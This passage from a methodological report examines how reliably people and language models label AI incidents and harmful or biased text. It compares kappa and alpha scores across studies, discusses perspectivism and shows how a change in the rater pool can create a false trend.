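| Category of harm | Jiao and colleagues | 2 coders, 150 incidents | Alpha 0.73 |
| Whether the vehicle risk event occurred | Mengesha and colleagues | 3 raters | Mean kappa 0.80 |
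| Whether the chatbot risk event occurred | Mengesha and colleagues | 4 raters | Mean kappa 0.87 |
| Cause of a service failure | Ranganathan and colleagues | 5 engineers, 31 incidents labelled again | Kappa 0.89 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the studies used different coefficients and chose their incidents differently. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is harder to dismiss. The three lowest scores are all for severity or likelihood, even though weighted kappa gives partial credit for close ratings and so is usually higher than ordinary kappa. The scores don't measure whether one annotator was consistently stricter than another, so they can't be used to tell how far apart two annotators' counts would be.

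### Why the labels diverge

The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes its reviewers' disagreements to differences in experience, incomplete incident reports, and classification schemes that require judgement about severity, causes and regulation. No study has varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed. The most useful evidence comes from studies in which the same people applied several labels to the same reports. The child-safety coders, for instance, agreed more on the category of harm than on the failure mode, and differences in coders or reports cannot explain that gap.

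Categories of harm can overlap, so annotators who agree on the facts of an incident may still classify it differently. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues classed this as harm to dignity and social identity, reasoning that the harm lay in how others saw the girls. An annotator who thought first of the girls' distress would choose psychological harm. When a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot, the researchers chose physical harm because they classified the case by its outcome. Exposure to toxic content is a subtype of both dignity harm and psychological harm, the two largest categories for individual children. The written rules settle such cases for people who have learned them, but another team could reasonably write different rules and get different totals.

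Annotators who can choose several categories no longer have to pick just one, but they must decide how many harms to list. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, the two coders could record up to two harms per incident and kept the most severe when there were more. A disagreement about severity could therefore also change the category.

Missing facts matter most when annotators classify incidents by cause. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures of AI systems into six classes and shows that several can look the same from outside. A wrong answer may be due to a missing check on legal citations, an outdated document index, or a supplier's unannounced change to the model. These causes belong to three different classes, and a newspaper reader can seldom tell which applies. Microsoft's engineers had logs, performance data and internal reviews of each failure, which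 probably helped them agree. Jiao and colleagues had only public reports, and the reports on 112 of their 1,331 incidents contained too little information to assign any category of individual harm.

Projects also differ in how they tell annotators to handle missing facts. CSET's instructions in the AI Incident Database allow annotators to record discrimination only on clear evidence, and to mark "unsure" if accounts conflict. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* instead assumed the worst case when it was unclear whether harm had occurred. For an incident in which a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, it assumed that the decision was wrong and that the owner suffered significantly. Annotators who required clear evidence might have recorded no harm. Two teams can therefore produce very different counts from the same reports, even if each is consistent.

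Annotators find it especially hard to agree about harm that did not occur. In 2025 a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore misidentified a student's bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Nobody was hurt. One annotator might rate the severity of the reported detention, which was brief and wrongful, while another might rate the shooting that could have followed. The second annotator would also have to decide how likely a shooting was and how much weight to give it.

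The scores fit this explanation. The lowest are for imagined harms, and the worst-case flag had the lowest score in the child-safety study. The flag's low score is weaker evidence than it seems, because kappa for a yes/no flag also falls when one answer is rare. AIAAIC, the repository of AI incidents and controversies, asks its annotators to mark a harm as actual if the sources explicitly state that it occurred, and as potential if they suggest that it is reasonably likely. This makes it possible to count the two separately, although annotators still have to agree on what is reasonably likely.

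Training is the remaining explanation, and its effect is hard to separate from the others. Ranganathan and colleagues revised their rules after a trial round and obtained the highest score, while the MIT pilot describes no such round for its reviewers. But the engineers also had an easier task, with only four causes to choose from and detailed records. High agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. When several factors contributed to a failure, the engineers' rules told them to choose the one that appeared first in the incident summary. Different people can apply that rule consistently, but the first factor may not be the most important.

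Training may also produce agreement only within the team. Jiao and colleagues' coders belonged to the group that wrote the definitions, so outsiders who had only the written definitions might agree less often.

### Disagreement that consensus labels hide

Some projects measure disagreement without publishing the results, and others publish only the labels that remain after discussion. AIAAIC is one of the projects that measured disagreement but didn't publish a number. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes nine rounds between February and April 2024, in which AIAAIC's volunteers made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. Their software calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident, and the group used the results to find and rewrite unclear definitions.

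Abercrombie and colleagues expected the average alpha to rise towards 1 as the definitions improved, but they give no average in their account of the rounds. Even a rising score would have been hard to interpret, because the same people rewrote and tested the definitions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody outside the working group had yet tried the taxonomy.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* covers 499 incidents. Its two coders trained together on a random tenth of them, labelled the rest independently and met periodically to resolve every disagreement. The description of the method includes no score for their agreement before these meetings, and the published labels do not show which incidents were clear and which required long discussion.

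If the full child-safety dataset was as difficult to classify as the 150 sampled incidents, the coders initially disagreed about the failure mode of roughly 360 of its 1,331 incidents. In the final data, the labels for those incidents look the same as the labels the coders agreed on from the start.

The AI Incident Database's description of CSET's labeling procedure gives no score for agreement between the two annotators. However, the database keeps labels from individual annotators in separate sets, one of which is called "CSETv1_Annotator-1", so anyone could compare them question by question, including whether tangible harm occurred and whether the technology was directly linked to it. If the sets preserve the labels as they were before colleagues reviewed them, the comparison would cover about 200 incidents, 20 times as many as the MIT pilot.

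Six projects described here had people classify publicly reported AI incidents. Three have published scores for agreement before the annotators discussed their labels: the MIT pilot, Mengesha and colleagues' test and the child-safety study. AIAAIC, CSET and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* give no such scores in their descriptions of how they assigned labels. Six projects are too few to estimate how often incident studies omit these scores.

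## How often do people agree about harmful or biased text, and is disagreement a mistake?

People who label text as toxic, unsafe or biased agree about as often as people who label AI incidents. In recent studies, kappa or alpha mostly falls between 0.4 and 0.8 for a yes/no label, and it tends to be lower for severity. Missing facts explain less of this disagreement than they do for incidents, because the annotators can all read the text itself. Some researchers conclude that much of the disagreement is a real difference of opinion about what is harmful, rather than error. If they are right, a trend in harmful text depends on whose opinions the labels record.

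### Hate speech and toxicity

For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues collected 541 German tweets about the refugee crisis. Two of the six researchers labelled each tweet. All six knew the published definitions of hate speech, but their alpha was only 0.38. The team then asked 56 internet users whether each of 20 tweets was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. Their alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29.

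Of the 56 participants, 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet. The definition didn't consistently improve agreement, but participants who saw it wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% for those who didn't. The two groups still ranked the tweets in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.90 between the shares of each group that called a tweet hate speech. An average over many people can therefore be repeatable even when individual labels aren't.

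For *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), at least ten paid online workers judged whether each of about 116,000 Wikipedia discussion comments contained a personal attack. Agreement (alpha) was only 0.45, even though the researchers had tried several wordings of the question and kept the one that produced the most agreement. They noted that a comment may have no single true class, since people judge it differently. They also trained some classifiers on the majority's label and others on the share of workers who saw an attack. Those trained on shares predicted the majority's label better in all four comparisons, so the size of a split, such as six to four, contained useful information that the majority label leaves out.

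Agreement has been slightly higher in most later datasets. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) used student annotators who went through three rounds of training. *Explain the Flag* (2026) covers tweets in three languages. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) describes an English dataset with three labels and a Portuguese one in which two experts chose between two labels. For *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), four annotators labelled 158 song segments.

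| What people had to decide | Source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an English post is normal, offensive or hateful | *Disagreeing Rationales* | Alpha 0.42 |
| Whether a tweet contains hate speech (English, Greek, French) | *Explain the Flag* | Alpha 0.54, 0.65, 0.74 |
| Whether a text is toxic | *Something Just Like TRuST* | Alpha 0.56 |
| How severe the toxicity in a song is | *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset* | Kappa 0.57 |
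| Whether a song is toxic | Same | Kappa 0.65 |
| Whether a Portuguese comment is offensive | *Disagreeing Rationales* | Alpha 0.75 |
| Whether a song contains profanity | *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset* | Kappa 0.84 |

The song labels follow the same pattern as the incident labels. Annotators agree most about profanity, which they can recognise from particular words, and less about severity. Part of that gap may come from the coefficient, a version of kappa for several annotators that counts near misses on a scale as full disagreement. *AfriHate* (2025) reports agreement of 0.46 to 0.81 across datasets in African languages, but it uses a more generous version of kappa, which assumes that annotators labelling at random would pick every category equally often. Rare categories don't lower those scores, so they can't be compared with the scores in the table.

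Annotators can also agree among themselves and still disagree with another team. *Explain the Flag* compared its new labels with the original datasets' labels and found generally low agreement. Agreement was lowest for French, the language in which its own annotators agreed most. The original French and English datasets seem to have used a narrower definition of hate speech. The two sets of labels would give different counts of hate speech for the same tweets.

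The largest study by far is *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), an audit of Twitter by Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets, with three labels per tweet. The researchers report that annotators agreed only moderately on the boundary between hate and non-hate and agreed most about extreme forms of hate. An estimated 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. A chart of violent hate alone would therefore have more reliable labels, but the same sample would contain less than a tenth as many tweets to count.

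### The safety of AI replies

Most datasets have three to five labels per text, which is too few to show how opinion divides. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 people in the United States and had each of them judge a chatbot's last reply in all 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke it. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work. The other 104 rated the reply unsafe 33% of the time and safe just over 60% of the time, and were unsure about the rest.

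Trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. Of the 350, 30% were labelled unsafe only by the experts and 4% only by the crowd. The experts therefore labelled about 90 more conversations unsafe than the crowd did, a difference of 26 percentage points.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports a similar one-sided difference between two annotators who judged whether exchanges with AI models were harmful. They agreed on 92.6% of the exchanges, with a kappa of 0.66, which the paper calls substantial agreement. But one flagged 161 exchanges, 56% more than the other's 103. These figures fit a sample of 1,050 exchanges in which the first annotator alone flagged 68 and the second alone flagged 10.

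Agreement also depends on how many difficult cases a sample contains. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for whether a prompt is harmful, but its prompts come from cases that a safety classifier got wrong. For *BabelSafe* (2026), people in 13 language settings checked labels a language model had assigned. They agreed with 88% of the labels on the original queries but only 73% of those on AI replies, which the researchers had designed to fall near the limits of a safety rule.

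Psychiatrists had the lowest agreement scores. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists completed a 90-minute training session, then each rated the same 360 AI replies to invented messages from people in distress on eight five-point scales. Alpha for the severity of potential harm was −0.001, no better than chance. Their ratings differed more for replies about suicidal thoughts, where one might expect clearer professional standards, than for replies about attention-deficit disorder.

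An alpha of zero overstates how much the psychiatrists disagreed. Across all the scales, their ratings deviated by only about half a point on average. One psychiatrist's severity ratings averaged 4.73 out of 5, so those ratings can't have varied much from reply to reply, and low variation reduces alpha even when raters give similar scores. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a severity rating of 5 means the most harm or the least.

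### Figures from two companies

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to users in serious mental health situations. OpenAI used their ratings to compare its new model with an older one. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

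OpenAI calls this "fair" reliability but doesn't report kappa. The clinicians' kappa was between 0.42 and 0.54 if they found half the replies undesirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they found a fifth undesirable. If every reply has one correct label, this much disagreement means their average accuracy was at most 85.5% to 88.5%. OpenAI cautions that future measurements may not be directly comparable, because its definitions and tools will change.

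The next month, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) described a test in which a model receives two requests on the same contentious topic, one from each political side. A grader then decides whether the model was equally helpful to both. The main grader, Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on this "even-handedness" label for 92% of the pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 for 94%. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed 85% of the time.

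Anthropic also reports a kappa of 0.76 for the two Claude graders in the notes to its published code. If this kappa and the 94% agreement describe the same labels, the graders would have agreed on about 75% of pairs by chance, which is what we would expect if each passed roughly 85% of them. Human graders who agreed on 85% of such pairs would have a kappa of only about 0.4. But the human exercise may have had a different mix of pairs, and Anthropic doesn't report a kappa for it.

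Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains where the GPT-5 and Claude graders differed on a sample of 250 prompts. Claude failed some pairs that GPT-5 passed, in which one reply was polite but didn't do what the user had asked, or one side got a clearer and more persuasive answer. The score of Meta's Llama 4 changed the most between graders. Both graders had the same written instructions, and neither had obviously misread them. They seem to have given different weight to the parts of a fair answer, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

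### The case for treating disagreement as error

The traditional view is that each text has one correct label, so when two annotators differ, at least one has made a mistake. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats this kind of disagreement as noise and attributes it to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and other human or methodological errors. Dataset creators often remove it by taking the majority's label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that use this method.

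The best support for this view comes from an experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another followed detailed guidelines, and the third had only a short definition of hate speech.

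| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal judgement | 74% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The guidelines must have produced most of the improvement, because the groups rated the same posts and people were assigned to them at random. The short definition did not help, just as Twitter's definition had not consistently helped in the study by Ross and colleagues. People given the short definition seem to have relied on their own views, since they disagreed about much the same posts as people asked for a personal judgement.

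Some annotators answer the wrong question. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a small set of rules, such as "unsafe if the conversation has these two features", to each DICES rater's labels. They then looked for rules that didn't appear in a similar model of the expert labels. Some raters had called a harmless reply unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge only the reply. This mistake can considerably change the total labelled harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, labels for the user's prompt matched people's labels for the whole exchange only 57% to 61% of the time, mostly because the models had answered malicious prompts safely.

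Better instructions don't eliminate disagreement, though. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) presents definitions meant to settle every borderline case. The one for harassment is over 300 lines long. In 301 of every 1,000 conversations, three people who had the full definitions still disagreed about whether the user intended non-violent crime. The figure was 43 for harassment and 23 for hate speech, but the test set has no hate speech category, so most of the hate speech answers were probably an easy "no".

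Berlin and Swanda examined cases in which most people disagreed with most of the language models given the same definitions, and found that the people made recurring mistakes. Annotators would put a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without checking whether it also met the definition of non-violent crime. The researchers argue that nobody can keep such long rules in mind while labelling, so annotators rely on intuition and the disagreement that the rules were meant to remove comes back.

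Röttger and colleagues say that detailed guidelines encode one belief about what is hateful, so equally clear guidelines from another team could produce a different count of hateful texts.

### Perspectivism

*Perspectivism* is the competing view that people with different experience can reasonably judge harm differently, and that a single label hides this. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) traces it to work by Valerio Basile, Barbara Plank, Federico Cabitza and others since 2021. If 30% of raters found a reply harmful, a perspectivist would record that figure rather than label the reply "safe" by majority vote. The 30% might include everyone who recognised a coded insult against their own group.

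In several datasets, disagreement is related to who the raters are, which it shouldn't be if carelessness were the only cause. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that raters who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and that young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied comments on which ratings formed two or more separate clusters. Across four datasets, dividing the raters by gender or race consistently explained more of this polarisation than random divisions of the same size did. The differences were larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious raters.

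Oesterling and colleagues give an example of disagreement between age groups. A user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The groups disagreed about whether a chatbot should correct a false belief or may politely avoid it, and neither had misunderstood the reply.

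The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues disagreed just as consistently. One scale rated how clearly a reply conveyed an AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and said in an interview that a reply needed to state explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another, whose ratings averaged 3.8, was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their ratings average close to 3, which matches neither standard.

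This example partly supports both views. A sentence in the instructions saying whether an explicit reminder was necessary would probably have removed most of the disagreement, but its writer would have had to choose between two defensible clinical standards. Oesterling and colleagues make the same point about safety policies in general, writing that clarifying an ambiguous rule often means deciding whose values it should follow.

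### How much do groups explain?

Group membership is a weak predictor of how any one person will label a text. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, the largest difference between age groups was statistically significant but tiny. The probability that a Gen Z rater would give a higher harm score than a Gen X rater was 0.503, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

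A small share of the variation can still matter for a total. Suppose the difference between two equal-sized groups of raters accounted for all of the 2.3%. The groups' average ratings would then differ by about 0.3 of a standard deviation. If ratings followed a bell curve and a chart counted the top 30% of all ratings, one group would flag about 25% of texts and the other about 35%. A single label would not reliably identify a rater's group, but charts based on each group would be visibly different.

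It is also hard to say how much disagreement is error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between AI replies. They disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than 25% of those cases. The rest may not all reflect different values, because some of the questions were probably ambiguous. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found comments whose polarisation no possible grouping of the raters could explain, but only in the two datasets with about five ratings per comment. They estimate that up to 20 raters per comment are enough for a reliable analysis, which is several times the usual number.

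The main objection to perspectivism is that it makes bad work hard to detect. If there is no correct label, a rater who didn't read the text may look the same as one with an unusual opinion. Röttger and colleagues accept that agreement scores then don't measure the quality of a dataset. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but say that separating sincere belief from error needs more research. Another objection is that a company must either remove a post or leave it up, so in practice it needs a rule that gives one answer. Berlin and Swanda therefore see disagreement as a sign that the written definition is incomplete and prefer to tighten it.

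Röttger and colleagues resolve much of this dispute by asking what the labels are for. If a chart is meant to show how many replies broke a company's written policy, each reply usually has a correct label, and annotators who depart from the policy are making errors. But disagreement is part of what the chart should measure if it is meant to show how many replies people would find harmful. They warn that many datasets serve neither purpose, because their creators gave annotators too little guidance to apply one standard and recruited too few of them to represent a population. A trend based on such labels has no clear meaning for either purpose.

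### The same texts with a different pool of raters

On the perspectivist view, the statement "13% of replies are harmful" is incomplete because the percentage depends on who rated the replies. A trend in that percentage is meaningful only if the raters come from the same specified population throughout.

Suppose a company has people rate the same 1,000 replies in two successive years. Every rater would flag 100 of the replies as harmful, only members of one group would flag another 100, and nobody would flag the other 800. Members would therefore flag 20% of the replies and other raters 10%. One randomly chosen rater labels each reply, and members make up 30% of the rater pool in the first year and 60% in the second.

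The expected share of harmful replies is (0.3 × 20%) + (0.7 × 10%) = 13% in the first year and (0.6 × 20%) + (0.4 × 10%) = 16% in the second. The chart rises by 23%, although the replies are identical and no rater has changed their mind. The relative rise would be the same if harmful replies were rarer. If other raters flag a share *r*, members flag 2*r*, and members make up a proportion *g* of the pool, the expected share flagged is *r*(1 + *g*). Raising *g* from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies that share by 1.6/1.3, or about 1.23, for any value of *r*.

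Taking a majority vote makes the false trend steeper. With three randomly chosen raters per reply, the majority flags a disputed reply only if at least two of the three are members, which has a probability of 22% in the first year and 65% in the second. With a very large panel, the majority flags none of the disputed replies in the first year and all of them in the second.

| Method | 30% members | 60% members | Apparent rise |
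|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per reply | 13.0% | 16.0% | 23% |
| Majority of three raters | 12.2% | 16.5% | 36% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 10.0% | 20.0% | 100% |

Agreement scores would not reveal the problem. If two randomly chosen raters labelled each reply, their raw agreement would be 95.8% in the first year and 95.2% in the second, and kappa would be 0.81 and 0.82. Both kappas are above Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80 because the raters agree on 90% of the replies, but the whole trend comes from the other 10%.

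The assumption that one group flags twice as often as the other is strong. With the smaller gap between 25% and 35%, the same change in the pool would raise the share flagged from 28% to 31%, an increase of about a tenth. But pools do change. Aroyo and colleagues collected two sets of ratings for DICES. More than half of the 173 raters for the larger set were in India, and all 123 raters for the smaller set were in the United States. Comparing the share of unsafe replies in the two sets would mean comparing different raters as well as different conversations.

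In the example, harm hasn't increased, whether or not disagreement is a mistake. If there is a correct label, one group is wrong about the disputed replies, and the true share of harmful replies is either 10% or 20% in both years. If both groups' judgements are valid, the share in both years is 20% for members and 10% for everyone else, or 15% for a population that is half members. The company could have reported any of these figures without showing a false trend if it had recorded which raters belonged to the group.

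## Does using a language model as the annotator solve the problem?

The false trend in the last example came from a change in the pool of raters, so a single rater who labelled every reply in both years would have avoided it. Few people could label a whole database, but a language model can, and it can relabel everything whenever the instructions change. In recent tests, models agreed with people about AI incidents roughly as often as people agree with each other, and sometimes more often. That makes them useful annotators, but it doesn't show that their labels are accurate enough to measure a trend. A model can repeat the same mistake across a whole archive, and other models often make that mistake too. Two models of similar accuracy can also lead an analyst to opposite conclusions.

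### How the MIT tracker labels an incident

The MIT tracker's tool calls Claude Sonnet twice for each incident, first to list and classify the harms and then to rate their severity from that list alone. It also records a confidence rating, which reflects whether the reports contained enough information to classify the incident reliably.

Mylius separated the two calls to make the severity ratings more objective. A report might quote a critic who calls a minor failure catastrophic, and a model that reads the quotation may rate the harm too high. But separating them means the second call cannot recover anything the first one missed. If the list leaves out an injury mentioned only in the fourth article, the model will rate physical harm as though nobody was hurt.

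In preliminary spot checks in 2025, Mylius found that the model's severity rating may have differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. On a five-point scale, one point can be enough to move an incident into or out of the "severe" group. Differences were more common for harms whose ratings depend on the wording of the reports than for harms that can be counted. A few differences were much larger, in some cases because the reports lacked detail or were inconsistent.

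### Eight models and ten incidents

The MIT AI Risk Initiative tested eight models in its 2026 pilot: four versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B, and Kimi K2.5. It compared the models' labels for the ten incidents with the two reviewers' consensus labels. The human baseline was the reviewers' agreement with each other before any discussion.

| What the models labelled | Agreement with the consensus, original instructions |
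|---|---|
| Cause | All eight comfortably above the human baseline |
| Severity | Several at or above the baseline, with Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 and Kimi K2.5 furthest above it |
| Risk domain | Most close to the baseline, Gemini 3 Flash clearly above it |
| Risk subdomain | Some below the baseline, by about one incident in ten |
| EU AI Act risk level | Four of the eight below chance |

Four models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3. With only ten incidents, a model whose ratings were unrelated to the consensus would get a negative kappa about half the time. The scores therefore suggest that these models' ratings were unrelated to the consensus rather than systematically reversed. The Initiative offers two likely reasons for the poor results, that the models had trouble telling the levels apart and that the human baseline was relatively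 high. A high baseline could explain why models fell short of it, but not why they scored below zero. Across all the models and instructions tested, 43% of errors were too high and 57% were too low, so they didn't lean strongly in one direction.

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' justifications, especially for ratings that differed from the consensus, and to propose five clarifications to the instructions. They tested each clarification separately, then all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every task. The Initiative concluded that using language models for classification is a viable way to scale up the tracker.

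### Is matching people good enough?

The human baseline for severity is a weighted kappa of 0.31 between two experts. That is low enough that a model can meet it while often differing from the consensus by a point or more.

The comparison also favours the models because the reviewers produced the consensus themselves, so they agree with it more than with each other. If they settled their differences over severity by adopting each reviewer's rating half the time, each reviewer's average penalty against the consensus would be half the penalty between the two reviewers, which gives a weighted kappa of about 0.65. A model that scored 0.45 would easily beat the published baseline but would agree with the consensus much less than either reviewer did. This may partly explain why all eight models, including the small ones, beat the baseline for cause.

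The improvement on EU risk levels is even harder to interpret, because the researchers tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents they used for scoring. Opus 4.6 read the models' mistakes on those incidents before writing the clarifications, so some of its advice may fit only them. Choosing the best of several attempts also favours lucky results. Suppose six versions of the instructions are equally good, and each leads a model to the consensus label for 60% of incidents in general. If their results were independent, there would be a 67% chance that at least one version matched the consensus on eight or more of the ten. Similar instructions produce similar mistakes, which lowers this chance, but ten incidents are too few to determine how much of the improvement was real.

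The Initiative acknowledges most of this. It treats differences of one or two incidents as noise and chose its preferred models for their results across several tasks. It plans a larger study with more incidents, some of them human-reviewed and set aside to check later versions of the tracker, and suggests using more reviewers per incident. The pilot therefore gives good reason to test the models further, but it is weak evidence of their accuracy.

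### Other tests on incidents

Mengesha and colleagues made a fairer comparison by treating a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as one more rater and measuring its agreement with each person separately. Both columns below therefore show agreement between two individual raters.

| What the raters had to decide | Mean kappa, two people | Mean kappa, model and person |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a vehicle incident has the right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
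| Whether the vehicle risk event occurred | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Whether a vehicle incident fits the whole question | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Whether a chatbot incident has the right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Whether the chatbot risk event occurred | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Whether a chatbot incident fits the whole question | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model did better than people on the decision that determines the count, even though it did worse on three of the four component decisions. This may be because it was instructed to answer "indeterminate" rather than "false" when in doubt. Confusing those two answers lowers the component scores but never changes the count.

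One person agreed perfectly with the model about which chatbot incidents to count. The researchers think the model's labels may have leaked to this rater, so they don't rely on the result. Without that pair, mean agreement falls from 0.81 to about 0.75, which is still above the figure for human raters. They ran one model once, and they say a stronger test would need a second model, a second run and at least five raters per topic.

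A few entries can also dominate the same tool's totals. For each matching entry, the tool estimates how many cases of harm the entry covers. Its total for chatbots and self-harm in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries account for nearly all of the rise. One concerns OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other assesses harmful chatbot characters on several platforms, so neither describes a single event. A kappa for matching would not reveal this problem, because it weights every entry equally.

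The best results so far come from Allmendinger and colleagues, who had Claude Opus 5.5 label 9,001 incidents from three databases. The model's kappa with a human coder, measured on 100 incidents, was 0.92 across all the labels. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, separately labelled a tenth of the incidents. Over three runs, the two models' kappa was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, which had 24 categories, but 0.73 to 0.80 for whether a harm arose in the system itself, in people's use of it or in its wider effects on society.

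Their written rules probably helped. A label is void unless it rests on a word-for-word quotation from the reports. The rules for close calls apply in a fixed order. One classifies wrong information that misled someone as misinformation, and a wrong action, such as a car's, as system failure. That rule would settle the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, which could otherwise go in either category. These scores show that a capable model can apply such rules much as a person does. But there was only one human coder, and the two models come from the same company. The labels also don't include severity, the hardest judgement for people.

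An average can also hide poor results for particular categories. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) had three older models sort 6,639 incidents, mostly software vulnerabilities, into 20 kinds of security risk or "out of scope", then checked samples by hand. Of the sampled incidents labelled as prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads, 93% belonged in that category. For weaknesses in the databases that models search for relevant text, 13% did, so a chart of that category would mostly count incidents that don't belong in it.

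The classifier behind their study's main ranking never used the label "out of scope", although about 38% of the human-checked incidents belonged there. It still put the risks in nearly the same order of frequency as the human labels did, with a rank correlation of 0.92, and newer classifications by four other models did not improve on that order. Models can therefore get a ranking roughly right while getting the counts badly wrong. It is much easier to rank categories that differ greatly in size than to measure a modest year-to-year change in one category.

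### What one fixed model improves

A model's clearest advantage is that it can relabel an entire archive when the taxonomy changes, while human annotators such as CSET's would have to start again. One of Mylius's main reasons for automating the work is that a model can apply a new taxonomy to old incidents and put datasets with incompatible labels into one scheme. The Initiative plans to relabel the whole AI Incident Database with its revised instructions. If the same model labels the incidents of 2016 and 2026 under the same instructions, a difference in strictness between two teams of annotators cannot create a trend.

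Using a language model as the annotator solves the problem only if the model stays the same throughout. According to Mylius's 2025 description, the tool calls "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", which changes with each release. Replacing the model partway through a series creates its own problems.

Repeatability also varies between models. In the MIT pilot, an average of 94% of Opus 4.6's labels stayed the same over three runs, compared with 69% of Haiku 4.5's. But Haiku was one of the three models that most clearly beat the severity baseline, so the most repeatable labels are not always the closest to people's.

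Some researchers run the model several times to improve their labels. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), for example, had a model classify every incident description three times and kept the categories that appeared at least twice. This removes some random variation, but it doesn't remove errors that the model makes every time.

Such errors are common. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compares repeated labels from four models with correct ones. When at least 91% of a model's runs gave the same label, that label was right 81% of the time, compared with 68% when half the runs or fewer agreed. Consistency helped predict accuracy for the better models but not for the smallest. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a higher error rate among consistent answers to difficult science questions. In one comparison, the answers reached a consistency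 of 0.8 for 77% of the entries, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Labelling news reports is easier, so the error rate there is probably lower, but consistent labels can still be wrong.

### Errors that models share

Taking the majority label from several models helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority's view among 100 people. If every pair of models had errors with the same correlation, *c*, then *n* models would be worth this many independent ones:

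effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

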